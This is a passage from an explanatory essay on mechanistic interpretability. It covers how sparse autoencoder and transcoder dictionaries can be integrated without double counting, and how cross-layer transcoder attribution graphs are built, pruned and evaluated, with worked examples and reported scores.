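Whether the dictionaries need integration or only combination depends on the quantity in question. Mitchell distinguishes between system properties that emerge from interactions and those that are merely aggregative, like the total mass of a protein assembly, which is the sum of its proteins' masses. The residual stream at a given depth is aggregative. If a later component takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, one can divide the result exactly among the components that wrote to the stream, so simple addition works for that quantity.

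Addition stops working when the question is why each component wrote what it did. A later MLP reads what earlier components wrote, and because it is nonlinear, its response to one part of the input depends on the rest. The exact division describes what the components contributed on this prompt, but not what the later ones would have written if an earlier one had written nothing. Explaining a typical behavior involves both what each component wrote and why, so it calls for some addition and some integration.

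### Checking an account against the network

In the protein case, Mitchell insists that there is "no third perspective" from which to judge the X-ray and NMR models. Scientists can check the models only against data from their instruments, not against the structure itself. Data from several perspectives can justify a model better than data from one.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, note that researchers know a neural network's architecture, training procedure and all its learned weights. Researchers can also perform any experiment on the network with arbitrary precision and follow all the consequences. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body and the shape of every relevant molecule.

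An integrated account of a network can therefore fail a direct test. If it predicts that removing a feature will lower a score by 2.4, a researcher can remove the feature and compute the new score. Knockout experiments test biologists' predictions in a similar way, but the organism may have developed differently without the gene. A network's weights stay the same while it processes a prompt, so the researcher intervenes on the same system each time. Later layers may still respond differently to the altered stream, but the researcher can measure that too.

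The weights are also close to the complete low-level description that Mitchell dismisses as a duplicate of the system. They support her view in one respect, since researchers have had them from the start and still can't explain most of what large networks do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the strange paradox of interpretability, which uses empirical methods to understand a formal object. But Mitchell doesn't consider that the duplicate is useful for checking simpler accounts of the system.

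This check has limits because the network's equations contain weights and activations, but no term for "Polish surname". A researcher can use them to calculate what happens when a certain vector is subtracted from the stream, but not to determine whether that vector was a sensible unit to choose. Two accounts with different units may also both pass every test anyone has tried. Knowing the equations therefore makes it much easier to check an account's predictions, but only slightly easier to decide which features to use to describe the network.

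### Philosophers on several explanations of one network

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) treats a decomposition of a network as a tool whose value depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalizes or detecting deception. On this view, a decomposition is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The paper rejects the assumption that a network has one correct set of parts, though some interpretability researchers write as if it did. It cites Mitchell for the view that understanding often requires integrating several models that don't reduce to one another.

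They do not explain how the integration would work. Their main example of how descriptions fit together is nesting, in which a part of one mechanism is itself a smaller mechanism. For instance, a neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the opening of ion channels. But neat nesting is one of the conditions under which Mitchell thinks simple combination may be enough. It also doesn't describe how an SAE relates to a transcoder, because neither one's features are mechanisms inside the other's.

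Kästner and Crook observe that each explanation method picks up a specific kind of information. Electroencephalography, for example, measures the brain's electrical potentials but not its structure. The results of different methods often remain unconnected, so researchers have to integrate them through further experiments and careful reasoning.

Their main example is a study in which Chris Olah and colleagues tried to explain how some neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, detect curves. They generated images that excited each neuron as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families and followed the connection weights back to the input. They found that simple edge detectors feed early line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

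The researchers then tried to rule out other explanations. They showed the network natural images to see whether the supposed curve detectors responded to real curves. They also used artificial images to test whether the neurons detected curves in general or just a few familiar curved objects, and found that the responses did not depend on color or fill. Finally, one of them set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the structure they believed they had found. This network responded to the same images much as the original did.

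Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one that a false account would probably have failed. That seems fair, since a mistake about a major connection would probably have changed the responses. But the reconstruction could respond similarly to the original without working the same way in every detail. The study also integrates several kinds of evidence about a single decomposition into neurons, so Olah and colleagues didn't have to reconcile two different lists of units, as someone who uses an SAE and a transcoder does.

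Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree with Williams and colleagues about whether there is a single target. They argue that a network has a unique "ur-explanation" of its behavior on a given range of inputs, an ideal explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's explanation is behaviorally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's intermediate steps. Their formal definition compares the activation $s_i$ that the explanation gives for each layer $i$ with the network's actual activation $x_i$, over a range of inputs.

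They also hold that the best explanation for a person depends on its purpose and on the concepts that person already has. Someone who wants to steer a model crudely can accept a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. This is consistent with the claim of uniqueness, because people can describe a single target at different levels of precision. Mitchell also assumes one objective world that scientists represent in many partial ways, but she denies that any object has a unique and complete representation. A unique ur-explanation therefore fits her view less easily.

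However, the formal definition is not enough to determine which dictionary is faithful. Any dictionary without reconstruction error, whether an SAE or not, matches the activation at its layer exactly, whatever features it contains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that the causal structure of the explanation should match that of the network at each stage, which is a stronger condition and is needed to choose between dictionaries.

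A researcher studying a single behavior may not need to decide whether the ur-explanation exists. If two accounts with different units predict the same results for every intervention anyone cares about, the researcher can use whichever is more convenient. If their predictions for an intervention differ, at least one account is wrong, and running that intervention on the network can show which.

### When one dictionary is enough

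Before integrating anything, a researcher should ask whether the purpose requires it. Suppose a company wants to flag every prompt that mentions a certain toxic chemical. It needs an SAE feature that is active on those prompts and rarely on others. The flag works even if the company doesn't know which MLP computed the feature or what later layers do with it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that help make this distinction. Harding holds that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the model uses that information in its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers can test for misrepresentation by inserting the relevant activations while the model processes another input and checking whether it then tends to mistake that input for one with the property. A detector only has to carry the information,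 but an explanation of behavior also requires evidence that the model uses it, because a feature can track a property perfectly and have no effect on the output in question.

An explanation may need only one kind of unit. Kästner and Crook discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. A second decomposition might have added detail, but it wasn't needed to explain the mistake.

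Other questions go beyond what one dictionary covers. Someone who asks why a model refused a particular request may want to know which features were present before the refusal, which earlier features produced them, and which words attention brought the information from. An SAE helps with the first question and transcoders with the second, but none of the three tools explains the attention pattern. Integration is worth attempting here, though every extra dictionary adds its own approximation errors to the account.

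### Counting one contribution twice

A constructed example shows what can go wrong when two accurate dictionaries meet. Imagine a residual stream with only two dimensions, at one token position, with normalization left aside. The token's starting vector, or embedding, is $(1,0)$. An MLP then adds to it, and a transcoder describes the MLP's output as the work of two active features. Feature $t_1$ writes $(2,0)$ and feature $t_2$ writes $(0,1)$. The output score is the sum of the stream's two entries, so the output reads the stream with the vector $(1,1)$:

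$$(1,0)+(2,0)+(0,1)=(3,1), \qquad (3,1)\cdot(1,1)=4$$

The embedding accounts for 1 of these 4 points, $t_1$ for 2 and $t_2$ for 1.

Suppose we also have an SAE trained on the stream after the MLP, with one feature active on this prompt. The feature's unit direction is $u=(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$. If the encoder reads the stream along the same direction and has no bias, the feature's activation is $(3,1)\cdot u=\sqrt{10}$, and its reconstruction $\sqrt{10}\,u$ is exactly $(3,1)$. The SAE therefore has no error on this prompt, and this one feature accounts for all 4 points.

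Adding up the contributions from both dictionaries gives 8, which is wrong because the SAE feature describes the total of the embedding, $t_1$ and $t_2$ and contributes nothing beyond them. The mistake is obvious in an example this small, but it would be easier to make in a real analysis with hundreds of active features, particularly if an SAE feature and a transcoder feature had similar labels and looked like two separate reasons for the same output.

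A better idea is to treat the SAE feature as a step between the sources and the output, as some researchers do when they explain attention. Each source contributes to the feature's activation, and the activation contributes to the score. For a source that writes the vector $s$, with $r=(1,1)$ as the vector that the output reads, the share that passes through the feature is

$$(s\cdot u)\,(u\cdot r)$$

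For $t_1$, the first factor is $6/\sqrt{10}$ and the second is $4/\sqrt{10}$, so their product is 2.4. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the embedding and 0.4 for $t_2$.

| Source | Vector it writes | Direct share of the score | Share through the SAE feature | Share the feature misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| $t_1$ | (2, 0) | 2 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| $t_2$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
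| Total | (3, 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

This removes the double counting and brings the total back to 4, but the individual shares have changed. To check which shares are right, we can remove $t_1$ by subtracting $(2,0)$ from the stream. This leaves $(1,1)$, and the score falls from 4 to 2. The true effect of $t_1$ is therefore 2 points, while the route through the SAE feature predicted 2.4.

The discrepancy comes from the part of each source that does not lie along $u$. The vector that $t_1$ writes is $(2,0)$, but the SAE feature can represent only $(1.8,0.6)$ of it. The leftover $(0.2,-0.6)$ lowers the score by 0.4. The leftovers from the embedding and $t_2$ are $(0.1,-0.3)$ and $(-0.3,0.9)$. All three sum to $(0,0)$, so the SAE reconstructs the stream perfectly even though it represents none of the three sources perfectly.

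Once $t_1$ is removed, the leftovers no longer cancel. The SAE reconstructs the new stream $(1,1)$ as $(1.2,0.4)$, for a score of 1.6. The missing 0.4 points are now in the SAE's reconstruction error. A researcher who looked only at the original prompt would see an error of zero and might conclude that the SAE feature was a safe intermediate step.

This does not show that SAEs are worse than transcoders. An SAE with one feature along $(1,0)$ and another along $(0,1)$ would have activations of 3 and 1 on this prompt, and routing the sources through those two features would give the correct shares. The single feature along $(3,1)$ might still suit another purpose. If the two dimensions nearly always occurred in a ratio of three to one, that feature would describe the stream more briefly than two features, and a later component might respond to the pattern as a whole.

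The error could also be in the transcoder. Subtracting $(2,0)$ from the stream lowers the score by 2 however the MLP works, so the experiment doesn't test whether the MLP computes $t_1$ as a unit. To test that, a researcher would have to delete the pattern that $t_1$ detects from the MLP's input and run the original MLP. If its output then changed by $(2,0.5)$ instead of $(2,0)$, the score would fall by 2.5 points, and the transcoder's account of $t_1$ would need correction.

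### Six requirements

The six requirements below are a proposed test of whether an account of one behavior has integrated its dictionaries. They derive from Mitchell's conditions and the dictionaries' equations, but they do not appear as a set in either literature.

1. The dictionaries describe the same behavior.
2. The account relates their features through common variables.
3. It counts each contribution once.
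4. It states what remains unexplained.
5. It represents interactions between the parts.
6. Interventions in the original network confirm its predictions.

Two results can seem to describe the same behavior but measure different things. One may concern the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens on a single prompt, and the other the average probability of a token over a thousand prompts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish a language model, which gives probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that uses it to produce text and may call other tools. A finding about the next token may not explain what the system does over a whole conversation. Crosscoders that compare two models help explain why a fine-tuned model differs from its base model, which is a different question from why the fine-tuned model gave a certain answer.

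Common variables are necessary because similar labels are weak evidence that two features match. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of its input. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle of a representation and the property it represents the content. An SAE feature and a transcoder feature might both be labeled "surname", and so seem to have the same content, but have different directions and activate on different prompts. A researcher can relate them by comparing what each reads from or writes to the residual stream at a given layer.

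Two directions can match closely without being the same. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, the cosine similarity between $t_1$ and the SAE feature is about 0.95. A researcher might easily treat them as the same feature on that basis, but the account that routed $t_1$ through the SAE feature overestimated its effect by a fifth.

An account can keep both dictionaries and still count each contribution once. It can list the sources of a state or the features of that state, or it can present the features as a step through which the sources act. It can't add the features to the sources as if they were further causes. The same caution applies to an SAE and a crosscoder that describe the same activation.

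Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for a causal chain without unexplained gaps, but dictionaries usually leave some reconstruction error, and attention patterns remain unexplained. As a compromise, researchers can report how much of the behavior passes through the errors and which attention patterns they take as given. The example suggests reporting the errors for each source as well as their total, since large errors can cancel.

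The acceptable size of the remainder depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. If researchers make both choices after seeing the results, almost any account can pass.

Mitchell distinguishes integration from combination because of interactions, so an account that leaves them out has only combined the dictionaries. Suppose a feature in a later layer has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two earlier features. The activation is 0.5 if both contributions are 1, but 0 if either one drops to 0.

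The activation is 0 when neither or only one of the earlier features is present and 0.5 when both are, so their effects are not additive. The effects of removal are not additive either, because removing either feature when both are present lowers the activation by 0.5, and the two losses sum to 1, twice the original activation. A diagram with an arrow from each earlier feature, each labeled with a contribution of 1, is correct, but a reader also needs the threshold to work out what happens when one feature is removed.

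Attention creates another kind of interaction, because the effect of a feature in a head's query depends on which features are in the key. An account that treats the attention pattern as fixed can still add up what the head carries from one position to another, but it can't predict how changing the query would change where the head attends.

The last requirement, confirmed interventions, must be met in the original network. A transcoder's features may respond to each other as the account predicts because the researcher calculated the prediction from those same features. Running the original MLPs provides independent evidence. Removing features in pairs as well as singly also helps, since single removals can hide an interaction, as with the two genes that back each other up.

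Mitchell's account of scientific laws suggests how broad the predictions should be. She argues that laws differ in stability, and that anyone using a less stable law needs to know which conditions it depends on. For example, Mendel's law that each of a parent's two gene copies reaches half the offspring holds widely. But it depends on sexual reproduction, which evolved, and some biological mechanisms distort the ratio.

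Some relations between dictionary features are also more stable than others. The alignment between two transcoder features is the same for every prompt, whereas a contribution that passes through an attention head depends on an attention pattern that may change with a single word. Researchers should state whether an integrated account's predictions cover one prompt, a family of prompts or any text, and test the account over that range.

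Interventions can also be too drastic. Deleting a feature, or multiplying it by ten, may put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces. Nobody built the account to cover such states, so a failed prediction there is weaker evidence against it than a failure after a small change. The equations determine what the network does in both cases, but the researcher has to decide which cases matter.

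More than one account may meet these requirements, and an account need not use all three tools. It may also meet some requirements better than others. Careful bookkeeping can do much to meet the first five, but only interventions can show that the result describes the network. When a prediction fails, the size of the error can help locate its source. In the example, the difference between the predicted 2.4 points and the observed 2 is exactly the part of $t_1$ that the SAE feature could not represent. In a real network, errors from several dictionaries and layers would usually be mixed together, and separating them would take more experiments.

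## How a cross-layer transcoder graph is built

Attribution graphs are a widely used way to trace one output of a language model back through hundreds of features. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the same day, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Each node in the main part of the graph is a feature that is active on the prompt, and each edge gives that feature's direct effect on a later feature or on the output.

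All the features in a cross-layer transcoder graph come from one dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), so the method doesn't have to reconcile an SAE with a transcoder. Any integration is in the design of the CLT and in how the graph connects the CLT's features to the rest of the network.

### One dictionary for all the MLPs

A CLT has a transcoder's target. At each layer $\ell$, an encoder reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ that enters the MLP, and the dictionary has to predict the MLP's output $y^\ell$. Like a crosscoder feature, a CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, here its own layer and every later one:

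$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Because of the sum, features from layers 1 to 5 jointly predict the output of the MLP at layer 5. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) describes ordinary transcoders as a degenerate case of this design, with no decoders to later layers.

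Training minimizes the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for activity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,z^{\ell}_i\big)$$

Here $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. Because $\tanh$ levels off at 1, raising the activation of a strongly active feature barely increases the penalty, so the penalty roughly counts active features. It also penalizes writing to several layers less than the basic crosscoder's penalty does. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the crosscoder's penalty uses the sum of the lengths, which is 4, while this penalty uses the length of the joined vector, which is 2.

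Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average of 88 features active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an average of 235 active features and a higher error, about 21.7%, even though its dictionary was larger.

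The extra decoders add many parameters. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 MLPs to approximate. Ordinary transcoders would need 17 decoder matrices, but a CLT needs $17 \times 18/2 = 153$.

The benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a shorter graph. In many transformers, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so normalization shrinks what earlier layers wrote relative to what later layers add. The model has to amplify information repeatedly to keep it usable. Ordinary transcoders represent each round of amplification with another feature, while a CLT can represent all the rounds with one. When the 18-layer model completed an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features at layer 1.

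In the ordinary transcoders' graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT's shorter graph leaves out this interaction, so it omits part of the mechanism if the original model also works that way.

### From an approximate copy to an exact one

With a trained CLT, a researcher can build a replacement model by replacing every MLP's output with the CLT's predictions. The attention heads run as usual. But a small error in one layer changes the next layer's input, and the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations. The errors compound, and the replacement model often predicts a different next token than the original.

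To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalization divides the stream, and hold both constant. At every layer and token position, they also add back the part of the MLP's output that the CLT missed:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model. Both start from the same token vectors. If their residual streams are identical entering a layer, the frozen attention patterns move the same information in both, so the streams are still identical when they reach the MLP. The CLT then predicts $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, and the correction adds $e^{\ell}$, giving $y^{\ell}$, the original MLP's output. The streams are therefore still identical entering the next layer, and the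 argument repeats up to the output.

This argument holds regardless of the CLT's quality. Even a dictionary with no features would match exactly, because $e^\ell$ would then contain the MLP's entire output. The exact match follows from how $e^\ell$ is defined, so it gives no evidence that the features are right. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds local replacement models for diffusion models, reports the same match up to rounding error.

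The match also holds only for one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction with ordinary transcoders, notes that the error terms are specific to the input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge elsewhere. The two models can give identical outputs on a prompt and still respond differently when someone changes a feature.

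Freezing attention and normalization also makes everything between one feature and the next linear. Both are nonlinear, so if they were left free, the effect of one feature on another would depend on everything else in the stream. Once they are constant, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold in each feature.

### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes represent the prompt's tokens, and feature nodes represent features active at a given position. Error nodes represent the corrections $e^\ell$. Output nodes represent likely next tokens, each measured by its logit, the score the model converts into a probability.

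Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$. What $s$ writes can reach $t$ in several ways. It can stay in the residual stream at its own position, which leaves it unchanged, or an attention head can carry it to another position. The head then multiplies it by a fixed matrix and by the frozen attention weight between the two positions. A path may include several such steps, and multiplying their matrices gives the effect of the whole path. Let $J_{\ell}$ be the sum of these products over all paths from layer $\ell$ at the source's position to the place where $t$ reads. Normalization contributes only constant factors. The edge weight is then

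$$E_{s\to t} = z_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} w_{\text{enc},t}^{\top}\,J_{\ell}\,w^{\ell}_{\text{dec},s}$$

The edge is the source's activation multiplied by the total alignment between what the source writes, after it has passed along the paths, and what the target reads. The sum stops before layer $\ell_t$ because what the source writes at or after that layer can't affect $t$. If $s$ and $t$ are at the same position, no attention head is involved, and $s$ writes to only one layer, the formula reduces to the product of activation and alignment that Dunefsky and colleagues used for ordinary transcoders.

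No path passes through an MLP. The features and error nodes already account for everything the MLPs output, so a path through an MLP would count the same contribution twice.

The target's pre-activation, its value before the threshold, is the alignment between its encoder vector and the stream it reads. That stream is a sum of token vectors, feature outputs and errors, each carried there by linear steps. The alignment with a sum equals the sum of the alignments, so the pre-activation $p_t$ is the sum of the target's incoming edges (apart from any constant bias terms in the dictionary):

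$$p_t = \sum_{s} E_{s\to t}$$

Here $s$ ranges over the embedding and error nodes as well as the features. Suppose a target has a threshold of 1.5, and its incoming edges are 1.2 from an earlier feature, 0.9 from a token, −0.3 from another feature and 0.4 from an error node. They add up to 2.2, which is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 2.2. Removing the first feature would leave a sum of 1.0, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop from 2.2 to 0 rather than fall by only 1.2.

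Researchers can compute all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients during training. The computation needed to build a graph therefore grows with the number of active features. For long prompts, researchers start from the output and trace back only from the nodes that seem to matter most.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT does not explain what produced them. Sometimes they hide most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from.

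A new graph is built for each prompt and includes only the features active on that prompt. The alignments between features don't depend on the prompt, but they can't replace these graphs, because a strong alignment may have no effect on anything the model does. Millions of features share the stream, and many pairs align strongly without ever being active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, this was true of a significant proportion of even the largest positive alignments.

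### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of these rescaled edges, $N^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $N^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

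$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if a feature supplies 40% of the input to a second feature, which supplies 50% of the input to an output node, this path adds 0.2 to the first feature's influence. The series ends because the graph has no loops. When there are several output nodes, the method weights each by its token's probability.

By default, the researchers keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. They report the cost as a completeness score, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features and tokens and not from errors, with pruned nodes counted as errors. For a prompt about the "International Advanced Security Group", the trade-off was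 as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The method uses absolute values, so a feature that strongly suppresses the output ranks as high as one that strongly promotes it. This is sensible for deciding what to keep, but the percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the behavior the pruned graph explains.

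Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. The grouping depends on the prompt. In the acronym example below, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) is a later attempt to automate this step.

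Grouping also compensates for dictionaries that divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all of them. A supernode labeled "say during" would contain different features on different prompts, so it is hard to tell whether two graphs with the same labels show the same mechanism.

The choice of groups can also make a messy graph look tidier than it is. In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues guarded against one form of this by fixing their labels and groups before they measured the effects of any intervention.

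### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the whole method with a prompt about a fictional organization. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", a single token in this model's vocabulary. The graph therefore has to explain one prediction, at the last position of the prompt.

Three main paths lead to the token "DAG", from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features at each word connect to features at the last position that promote the word's first letter in the right place. For example, the "Digital" features connect to a group labeled "say D_", and the "Analytics" features to one labeled "say _A". Attention heads carry the information between positions, and the MLPs at the last position amplify it. The letter features then feed groups such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", which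 raise the score of "DAG".

Each word also has a direct edge to the output, for information that attention heads carry there without passing through another MLP. Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym and that it began with N. These also raise the score of "DAG", because the model has to continue the acronym rather than start a new sentence or repeat the N.

To check these paths, the researchers reversed the sign of one group's activations at a time in the original model and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear one. That group contained a single feature, while "say D_" contained six, so part of the difference in effect may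 come from how many features the CLT used for each group.

The word "National" scarcely appears in the graph. One reason may be that the prompt already contains its letter, so the word contributes nothing to "DAG". But a person would still need "National" to work out that the N stands for the first word and that the next letter should come from "Digital". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the model uses the word in a similar way, to direct attention to the right places. The graph can't represent this effect because it takes the attention patterns as given.

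Their interventions could not test this hypothesis because they also kept the attention patterns fixed. If someone altered the "National" features and let the patterns change, the heads might attend to different words. If the heads still attended to the same words, "National" may matter little. Either way, a missing edge in an attribution graph means only that a feature has no direct effect through the paths the graph includes.

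### Open tools

When the method appeared, few people outside Anthropic could use it because nobody had released code for the whole procedure. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library and a website, Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate and label a graph in a browser. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the library needs only one prompt, whereas earlier open software required a set of examples and a measure of success. It also handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion before. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organizations counted more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia in a 2025 review.

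Many of these open graphs use ordinary transcoders instead of a CLT. The *circuit-tracer* library at first supported only ordinary transcoders, which take less compute to train and less space to store. It later added support for CLTs, and version 0.5.0 lists them for Gemma 2 (2B), Llama 3.2 (1B) and GPT-OSS (20B), but lists only ordinary transcoders for the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The steps for building a graph are the same with either type. In the tests that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report, CLTs generally did better even with the same number of parameters, though the gap was not dramatic.

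The tools make it practical to compare many graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced how Qwen 3 models of different sizes complete rhyming couplets, using up to 100 examples per model. Each graph took between a few seconds and a minute or two. The larger models had features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line that helped choose the last word of the second. Replacing those features with ones for another sound made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

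Training the CLT is still the step that takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 (2B) would take roughly 210 hours to train on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9B version would take about 3,800. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that combines training with automatic labeling and graph building. They trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 (1B) in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

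Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open-source implementation to train CLTs on a language model of this size. But the 2025 review had already reported results from CLTs for the same Llama model, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had released training code. The main advance is probably convenience, since a university group can now train a CLT, label its features and build graphs with one package. CLT-Forge still freezes the attention patterns. Neuronpedia added graphs with attention features in April 2026, but at first only for a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*).

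## Whether these graphs already integrate

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph explains one output on one prompt, so all its parts concern the same behavior. Its edges are all measured in the same unit, and no contribution is counted twice. Someone using a separate SAE and transcoder would have to arrange all of this by hand.

Double counting can still return when researchers intervene on a feature. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and in the original network the layer 3 MLP responds to the layer 2 MLP's output. If a researcher boosts both of the feature's outputs while the network runs, the layer 3 effect occurs twice, once directly and once through layer 2. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them at those values, so that only later layers can respond. The measured effect then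 depends on where the range ends, and the method hides most knock-on effects within the range.

A skeptic could say that these graphs have nothing to integrate, because all their features come from one dictionary. Mitchell's protein models each contain something the others lack, whereas the CLT just replaces separate dictionaries, which would be unification by replacement.

But the graph also includes attention heads, which researchers describe using the network's own weights instead of the dictionary. The heads are needed to explain how the first letter of "Digital" reaches the end of the prompt, and the CLT features are needed to explain how the model assembles "DAG" from its letters. So the graph joins two partial models. Whether it integrates them or only combines them depends on how it treats their interactions.

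### What the features leave unexplained

A local replacement model matches the original output even with a bad dictionary, so Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Besides the completeness score, which concerns each node's direct input, they use a replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node.

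The replacement score falls much faster than completeness as paths get longer. In a simple chain of five steps where errors supply 10% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.9, but only $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar numbers for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers. It compares the usual kind of CLT with one that activates exactly 360 features per token and learns during training how to divide them among the layers.

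| Transcoders | Model and prompts | Replacement | Completeness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 18-layer model, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | Same model and prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| CLT, usual JumpReLU design | Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | 0.59 | 0.90 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| CLT, one limit for all layers | Same model and prompts | 0.62 | 0.90 | Zhuo and colleagues |
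| CLT | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 (1B) | About 0.8 | About 0.95 | Draye and colleagues |

Only the rows that share a model and prompts allow a fair comparison. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model's prediction was correct but not certain, and the next token was rare and had not appeared earlier in the text. Draye and colleagues show a graph with a replacement score of 0.77, but its prompt is about the opposite of "large" and is probably easier. The table compares CLTs with per-layer transcoders on a single prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also found that, on average, switching to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change they made.

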